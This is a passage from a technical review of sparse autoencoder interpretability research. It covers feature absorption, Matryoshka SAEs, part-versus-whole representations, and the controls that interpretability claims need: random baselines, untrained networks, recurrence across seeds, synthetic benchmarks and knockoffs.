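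The Einstein unit also had a component for words that start with a capital E, and a rugby unit had one for words that start with R. Absorption would produce this pattern, because a unit for a specific word would take on the direction for that word's first letter.

The second-level units were similar to the units of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the second-level decoder vectors with the closest ones from the small SAE, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This supports their view that units in large SAEs are often combinations of units in smaller ones. The result doesn't show that the smaller SAE's units are the parts the model uses, since some of them, like the weekday unit, may be averages of more specific features.

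### Nested dictionaries

If wide SAEs lose their general units, one solution is to make those units necessary for reconstruction. A Matryoshka SAE does this by requiring the first few thousand units to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions.

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only a general unit with direction g, and the full dictionary adds a unit for a specific feature with direction s. The two directions are orthogonal and have length one. For the input g + s, the general unit can reconstruct g, which leaves the smallest dictionary with a squared error of 1. If the specific unit absorbs g and the general unit no longer activates, the full dictionary still reconstructs the input perfectly with one fewer active unit, but the smallest dictionary reconstructs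 nothing and its squared error rises to 2.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) first shows the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 units had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 units, Lily and Sue had their own units, and the general unit no longer responded to them. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 units had units for both names and a general unit that also responded to them.

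They then trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 units on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The smallest nested dictionary had 2,048 units. With an average of 40 active units per token, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Units needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is a large improvement for a small loss in reconstruction, although training took about 50% longer. The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without affecting others. As they got wider, they stayed the same or improved on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

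Their automated interpretability scores, however, were about the same as those of BatchTopK SAEs. These scores are a poor guide to whether an SAE has part-like units. A unit for one word is easy to describe, so an SAE can score well even if many such units have absorbed more general features. The average over 1,000 units would also hardly change if a few letter units failed to fire on some of the words they should cover.

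The first-letter results may overstate how well nesting prevents absorption. First letters are common enough to appear in a small dictionary, but a rarer general feature might first appear in the largest one, alongside the specific features that could absorb it. Nesting doesn't prevent absorption between units that enter at the same level, because they contribute to exactly the same reconstructions, and more than half of the 65,536 units enter at the last level. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* likewise concludes that nesting greatly reduces absorption, splitting and composition but doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs.

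### Do sets of units compose predictably?

Bolik and colleagues tested whether the units for "shovel" stay active on "yellow shovel". They took 200 nouns, added up to five adjectives before each one, and put every phrase into the same sentence ("This is a ..."). They then compared the units active on the noun itself. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's original units, and more adjectives switched off more units. The pattern was broadly the same in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

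TopK SAEs can't pass this test because their number of active units is fixed, so any new unit for "yellow" has to replace another. Most of the SAEs in the study had no such limit.

Some of the loss in real models may be legitimate. Changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" moves the noun one position later and puts an adjective before it, so a unit for "noun straight after an article" should switch off. Replacing "a" with "another" or "the" barely changes the meaning, and the number of units that change could serve as a baseline for the loss from adding an adjective.

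Absorption could also contribute if a unit for yellow tools replaced a more general one. But Bolik and colleagues found similar trends in Matryoshka SAEs, which should have much less absorption, so they doubt it is the main cause.

Bolik and colleagues also looked at the score each lost unit had before the activation function. Among units that had been active in earlier layers, about 80% had a score near zero on the noun, and few had a strongly negative score. They take this to mean that the evidence for these units had disappeared, not that something had suppressed them. But a score near zero is consistent with both explanations. In the toy model of absorption, the general unit's encoder vector is g − s, so its score on the input g + s is exactly zero even though g is still present.

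A related experiment compared sets of active units with human categories such as birds. The overlap between two words' sets recovered these categories no better than the similarity of the model's raw activations did. The overlap was also essentially unrelated to how typical of its category people considered each member, such as a robin or a penguin. We therefore can't yet treat a set of active units as a list of a thing's properties.

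### Fifty attributes or a thousand animals

According to an argument that began in a forum comment, a model may compute with parts while an SAE trained on its activations returns wholes, each with a sensible name.

Imagine a model that draws any animal on request. Its first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers that describe the animal, such as its furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers. If we train an SAE on the later layers using requests for many animals, it will probably learn units for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a wider SAE might add "fat giraffe". These units are interpretable, but the drawing layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If we set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the model will draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

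In this example, the SAE's units are prototypes of the data, and the model's parts are the attributes. The sparsity penalty makes this outcome likely. Describing an elephant with attributes could take fifty active units, which is about the total that many SAEs allow per token. By the earlier arithmetic for composites, the L1 penalty would be about seven times as high as with a single elephant unit.

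One reply is that a language model does far more than draw animals. An SAE has to cover all of the model's tasks with a limited number of units, so it may not have room for a thousand animal units when fifty attribute units would do. This makes the problem less severe in narrow SAEs, but a wide SAE has more room for individual animals and other composites.

Bushnaq's later version of the argument is harder to answer by choosing the right width. Here the model has a thousand animal directions within a space of fifty attributes, and it uses both. Some circuits look up facts about elephants. Others use attributes directly, for example to work out that a furry animal could cause problems for people with allergies. The same size attribute might also apply to houses and economies. How simple a circuit looks then depends on the dictionary:

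| What the circuit uses | Connections with animal units | Connections with attribute units |
|---|---|---|
| One animal | Few | 50 |
| One attribute | 1,000 | Few |

Combining both sets of units doesn't help. The animal units add up to the whole activation, and so do the attribute units, so using both at full strength would produce twice the activation. If we halve every unit's activation, a circuit that uses only the elephant direction appears to get half its input from the elephant unit and half from fifty attribute units.

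A commenter objected that an animal in this model is just a bundle of attributes, and that the attributes must be the real basic units because the model couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with identical attributes. Bushnaq agreed that an elephant always comes with attributes, but replied that the elephant direction still matters because some circuits use it, and that those circuits would be very hard to recognise from attributes alone. If he is right, "elephant" is a bundle of attributes for some circuits and a basic unit for others, and no single dictionary can represent both correctly.

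The argument is a thought experiment, and nobody knows how often real language models work this way. But Chanin and colleagues' experiment on the word "short" is a small real example. The SAE gave the word its own unit, but the model used the "starts with S" direction inside that unit when asked to spell the word.

### How to tell which one the model uses

An SAE's training data can't show whether its units behave like parts. Two models could have identical activations in one layer, while the next layer uses attributes in one model and whole animals in the other. An SAE trained on that first layer would be the same for both models. Stitching and second-level SAEs have the same limitation because they don't measure what the later layers do.

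If a thousand animal units have decoder vectors that nearly fit into fifty dimensions, the units probably share a smaller set of attributes. But the vectors would fit this way in both the model that draws animals and Bushnaq's, so their geometry doesn't show whether any circuit uses the animals as wholes.

Changing the activations is more informative. Researchers could estimate a direction for size from some animals and add it to others, including in combinations the model is unlikely to have seen. If the model uses size as a part, the change should affect its answers about size in the same way for every animal and leave its other answers unchanged. If the model relies on representations of whole animals, the effect should vary from one animal to another, and the change should often fail on unfamiliar combinations.

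Researchers could also remove one attribute from an animal unit's decoder vector, as Chanin and colleagues did with the S direction, and see which of the unit's effects disappear. For an elephant unit, removing size might change the model's answers about whether an elephant fits through a door but not its answers about where elephants live. That result would show that different circuits use different components of the same unit.

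In both experiments, someone has to think of the attribute first and then find its direction. Bushnaq suggests starting from the model's weights instead, splitting them into simple circuits and checking which directions each circuit reads and writes. In his example, this would find both the animals and the attributes without requiring them to form a single dictionary.

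## Which controls must a claim of interpretability pass?

An automated interpretability score measures how well a description predicts when a unit is active. A unit for "elephant" would score high whether the model uses a representation of the whole elephant or only of its attributes. The score also doesn't test whether the network learned the feature or whether another SAE would find it, so each of these three questions needs its own control.

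### How automated scoring works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use a typical procedure:

1. Choose 200 units at random, leaving out those that are almost never active.
2. For each unit, collect up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly, and ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Assemble 100 test passages, of which 50 activate the unit at various strengths and 50 are random passages that don't.
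4. Give a second language model the description and have it predict which passages activate the unit. The score is the fraction it gets right, so guessing gives 0.5.

In a variant called fuzzing, the second model sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the unit. The older method, which Cunningham and colleagues used, correlates predicted and actual activations. A score of 0.57 is respectable as a correlation but close to guessing as a fraction of correct answers, so scores from different procedures can't be compared directly.

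A description can score well and still miss much of what a unit does. Suppose a unit responds equally often to Socrates and to Los Angeles, but the 15 passages that activate it most strongly are all about Socrates. The description will mention only Socrates. The second model then classifies all 50 inactive passages correctly and half of the active ones, for a score of 0.75.

Balanced test sets also hide false alarms. Suppose a unit is active on one passage in 1,000, and its description is right 90% of the time on both active and inactive passages. The description scores 0.90 on a balanced test set. In 1,000 ordinary passages, though, it would match about 100 that don't activate the unit and at most one that does.

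Zhang and Wang replace the yes-or-no question with a ranking. The second model sees three passages, on which the unit's activation is low, medium and high, and has to put them in order. To test this, they wrote two descriptions for each of 80 synthetic units, a correct one and one that swapped the medium and high cases. The correct description scored higher for all 80 units with ranking, but for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring. The yes-or-no result is expected, because both descriptions are the same about when the unit is active at all.

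### Random baselines

If an SAE's score reflects what it has learned, an SAE prevented from learning should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues trained three such baselines alongside ordinary SAEs. The first has a frozen random decoder, and the second has a frozen random encoder. In the third, each decoder vector can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They added this third baseline after noticing that an ordinary SAE reached most of its final reconstruction quality in the first 5% of training, while most of its decoder vectors were still close to where they started.

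These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active units per token, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Interpretability | Variance explained | Single-unit probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.87–0.88 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | – | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | About 30% of units above 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

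The causal editing measure is the RAVEL score, which Vafaii and colleagues also used. The paper's abstract compares trained SAEs with baselines (SAEs first) on interpretability (0.90 against 0.87), probing (0.72 against 0.69) and causal editing (0.72 against 0.73). Each baseline figure comes from the best baseline for that measure, and no single baseline achieves all three.

The interpretability result is also less surprising because the baseline that scored 0.87 has a fully trained encoder, and automated scoring uses only when a unit is active, which depends on the encoder. The baseline's decoder isn't very random either. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas a random direction would typically have about 0.02. The frozen encoder is the fairer control for interpretability, and most of its units scored 0.7 or less.

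Still, 30% above 0.7 is a lot for units whose encoder vectors are random. This is probably because the language model already places similar texts close together, so a random direction with a high enough threshold can pick out a group of related passages. A few readable units are therefore not evidence that the SAE learned anything.

The editing scores should be compared with the score of an edit that does nothing. That score would be about 0.5, because the metric averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, trained and frozen SAEs all scored between 0.48 and 0.53, so they may be similar there only because none of them could edit anything. The layer 12 result is more troubling, because the nearly random decoder matched the trained one and both scored well above 0.5.

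Trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in editing, with three training runs per SAE. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general, and some measures pass this kind of check. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs on image embeddings with two controls, an untrained SAE and random activations. Both controls scored clearly lower when units were matched to labels and when they were tested with edited images. Two other scores hardly changed, and one was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

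### Untrained networks

Another control is to train the SAE as usual, but on a randomised network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance, and in others they kept only the trained token embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

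In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. A random network turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can easily learn a unit for that word, and a language model can easily describe the unit. The description is accurate, but the unit comes from the text, not from anything the network learned.

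Heap and colleagues found a measure that distinguishes trained networks from randomised ones. They took the passages that activated each unit most and calculated the entropy of its activation over different tokens. The entropy rose in later layers of trained networks, where units responded to a wider range of words, but stayed low in randomised networks. However, entropy doesn't measure interpretability, because a unit that responds to unrelated words also has high entropy.

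Scores for trained and random networks overlap only in some cases. Scores for random networks were lower in the smaller Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. Researchers therefore have to repeat the control for each kind of network.

### Do the same units come back?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations in the same order can still start from different random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the units of such SAEs one to one, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. Each time, they chose the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. A unit counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

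By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 units on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their units, and two with about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the units in any one of them had no match in the other eight. The overlap was smaller for wider SAEs and those with more active units, and longer training increased it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

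Shared units had better interpretability scores on average, but many unshared units also scored well. One unshared unit was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to word fragments, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. So a good description doesn't mean that a second training run would find the same unit, and any one SAE misses many interpretable units.

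An unshared unit may still reflect structure that recurs across runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that units that fail to recur contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and mostly respond to rare surface forms. But groups of these units occupy the same low-dimensional regions in every run. Different SAEs seem to divide the same region along different axes, much as the SAEs in the earlier toy experiment could describe a plane with single features or with pairs.

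Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic reading. Under their assumptions, an SAE with suitable sparsity recovers the most common true features first, and a larger SAE adds rarer ones. Paulo and Belrose's most frequently active units did recur in all nine SAEs, and the rarest appeared in only one. But between those extremes, units with closer matches tended to be active less often, which the theory doesn't explain.

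The amount of training data affects recurrence more than it affects most scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token SAE even with the smaller amounts of data, and interpretability scores were sometimes higher with less data. But only 2% of units met Paulo and Belrose's standard for recurrence at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million.

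Even those figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the unit has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose warn about this problem in the Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from one seed. A test of recurrence needs SAEs trained from different seeds, because sharing initial weights will produce some of the agreement.

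### Tests with known answers

Synthetic data lets researchers check directly whether an SAE has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional inputs from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 units. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%.

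This test is demanding because the rule of thumb that earlier gave 920 dimensions for a million concepts gives about 100 here, which leaves no spare dimensions. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the task is possible, but TopK had no such advantage on Gemma, where the frozen baselines did about as well against it as against the other designs.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic data set. It has 16,384 features, of which 10,880 belong to 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. Some features are much more common than others, and there are more features than dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum test, because a design that fails on data that really are sums of directions is unlikely to work on a language model.

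Researchers can also use data with known features to test the measures themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on these data and compared their scores on common benchmarks with how well their decoder vectors matched the true features. Sparse probing scores tracked this match reasonably well, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 on most tasks. But with 16 units per probe, almost every SAE reached 99% accuracy at detecting single features, including SAEs whose average match with the true features was only 0.56.

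Spurious correlation removal, which tests whether removing units stops a classifier from relying on an unwanted cue, did much worse. With ten units removed, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed, better SAEs tended to get lower scores (a correlation of −0.64). Brzozowski and Chung's evidence for fixing the inner product of encoder and decoder vectors is therefore weaker than it looked, because it came partly from a test of this kind.

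Automated interpretability, the most widely used score, is the hardest to validate. It can't be checked this way because synthetic features have no text to describe.

### False discoveries

If none of the 32,768 units in an SAE had anything to do with sentiment, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 1,600 of them by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls for these false positives with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the units.

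Each knockoff should have the same correlations with the other units as the original does, but no connection to the label beyond what the original units already provide. A classifier then receives both the units and their knockoffs. For unit j, let βⱼ be the weight it gives to the original and β̃ⱼ the weight it gives to the copy. The test statistic is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A unit with no real connection to the label is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so large negative values of W show how many large positive values to expect by chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method selects all units above the smallest threshold τ for which

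(1 + number of units with W ≤ −τ) / (number of units with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active units of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method selected 129 units, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 units had a W of −0.158 or lower.

The test doesn't justify Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A unit for commas may be interpretable but have nothing to do with sentiment. The method can also reject a useful unit if another unit carries the same information. The 10% guarantee requires knockoffs that imitate the real distribution of activations. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but an SAE unit is usually exactly zero on many inputs, so the true error rate could exceed 10%.

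### Units that do most of the work

Interpretability scores are usually averages in which every unit counts equally, but units don't contribute equally. Zhang and Wang define a unit's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

ρᵢ = zᵢ / (z₁ + … + zₘ)

In more than 600 SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 128,000 units each, the ten most frequently active units accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation, and for over 30% in some SAEs.

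Zhang and Wang ranked the units by average dominance and used their three-passage test to score a sample from each quarter. In the most dominant quarter, the second model put 61.8% of the triples in the right order, compared with 64.1% for the other units (guessing would give 17%). The gap was about five points for TopK SAEs and six for BatchTopK, but was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. The gap persisted when they compared units that were active about equally often.

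A difference of 2.3 points is statistically clear but small. Even if the top quarter carried 90% of the activation, weighting by dominance would lower the average by only about 1.5 points. The difference in redundancy is larger, since units in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (units whose decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.7) as the average active unit.

Such duplicates can be hard to spot from their descriptions, so a reader may count them as two features. In one SAE on Pythia-160M, one unit was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active together on only seven tokens, and their encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.21. But the model received nearly the same signal from both. Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either vector to the model's activations raised the score of the same next word by a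 similar amount.

### When the measures disagree

An improvement on one measure often leaves another unchanged. Naihin and Stambler provide a clear case. The dot product in an ordinary encoder increases with the length of the input. Most current language models rescale each activation before using it, which largely removes that length. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, therefore replaced the dot product with

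score = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w) + bias

where x is the input after subtracting the decoder's bias, w is the encoder vector, and training chooses a and b. With a = 1 this is the usual dot product up to a scaling factor, and with a = 0 only direction matters. Training settled on an a of about 0.26 when all units shared one value, and an average of 0.08 when each unit had its own.

The results for SAEs with 65,536 units on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B were:

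| Measure | Dot product | Cosine, one shared a | Cosine, separate a for each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
| Single-unit probing | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Units judged interpretable | 20.1% | 21.3% | 19.2% |

Probing improved by about 14 points, while the share of interpretable units hardly changed. With 1,000 units judged per SAE, differences of two points could easily be due to chance. The two measures can diverge this much because probing uses only the best unit for each concept, whereas the interpretability figure is an average over the dictionary. A few dozen good new units could greatly improve probing while barely changing the average.

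Naihin and Stambler found that many of the ordinary SAE's units responded mainly to long activations, and they argue that these took the place of units for content. On the longest quarter of activations, the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long, so part of the gap may come from a weak baseline. The improvement did not extend to sentiment, where the dot product was 3.5 points ahead.

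Chanin's audit suggests that such disagreements are normal. When he compared very different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the benchmarks' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. For variants of a single design, the average was 0.08, so the winner depended mostly on the choice of benchmark. Scores also change when a benchmark is repeated on the same SAE. Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 in automated interpretability, or 0.035 in the standard version of single-unit probing, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. For a newer version of probing with 113 data sets, the threshold is 0.004. BeFOND's lead of 0.015 in single-unit probing would therefore count as noise under the standard version's threshold but as a real difference under the newer one's.

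### Applying the controls to parts

Researchers designed most of these controls to test whether units are interpretable, and a claim that units are part-based needs different versions of them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) starts to combine these controls. It trains ordinary SAEs from five seeds and SAEs with random decoders from five other seeds, and measures both on images.

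Random baselines matter even more for parts than for interpretability, because random units can score well on some measures of part-likeness. A unit with a random encoder vector may be active on unrelated inputs from many classes, alongside many different units. If we count classes and co-active units, it would look more part-like than the horizontal bar that appears only in 5s and 7s. Random decoder vectors could also do well on part of the addition test, because they are nearly orthogonal in thousands of dimensions and adding one to an input would hardly change the other units' activations. The test therefore has to include the network's output, and the trained SAE has to beat both frozen versions on the whole set of measures.

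An SAE applied to an untrained language model will find units for single words. These units recur in different sentences and combine with other units, so they are trivially parts of a text. To show that a trained network has learned part-like units, one would need to find units that respond to many words with a common property, such as "starts with S", and that have no counterpart in the untrained network.

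Comparisons across seeds need a stricter cosine threshold than the usual 0.7. If p and q are orthogonal parts, the cosine between p and their composite (p + q)/√2 is 0.71, so a threshold of 0.7 would count a part and a composite as the same unit. A threshold of 0.9 would separate them. Each matched unit should also pass the tests for parts, because a common template can recur in every run.

Synthetic benchmarks should check when units are active as well as where their decoder vectors point. In the earlier absorption example, the general unit's decoder vector matched its feature perfectly, but the unit was inactive on a fifth of the inputs containing that feature. A benchmark for parts should also keep some combinations of features out of training, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues did, and include some true features that are composites, like Hoyer's double bars. Without composites, an SAE that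 always splits its input into the smallest pieces would get a perfect score.

Searching thousands of units for one that fits "landing gear" will turn up some good matches by chance. Researchers should choose the unit on one set of images and report its scores on another. Each photograph should belong to only one set, so that patches from the same aircraft don't appear in both. Knockoffs, which are synthetic activations used as controls, could limit false matches when there are many part labels, provided they reproduce the zeros in real activations.

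Finally, researchers should report how much of the reconstruction the part-like units supply, as well as how many there are. Costa and colleagues' matching-pursuit SAE has a dictionary that mixes part-like units with digit templates. Counting units alone could make this dictionary look mostly part-based, even if the templates supply most of each image.
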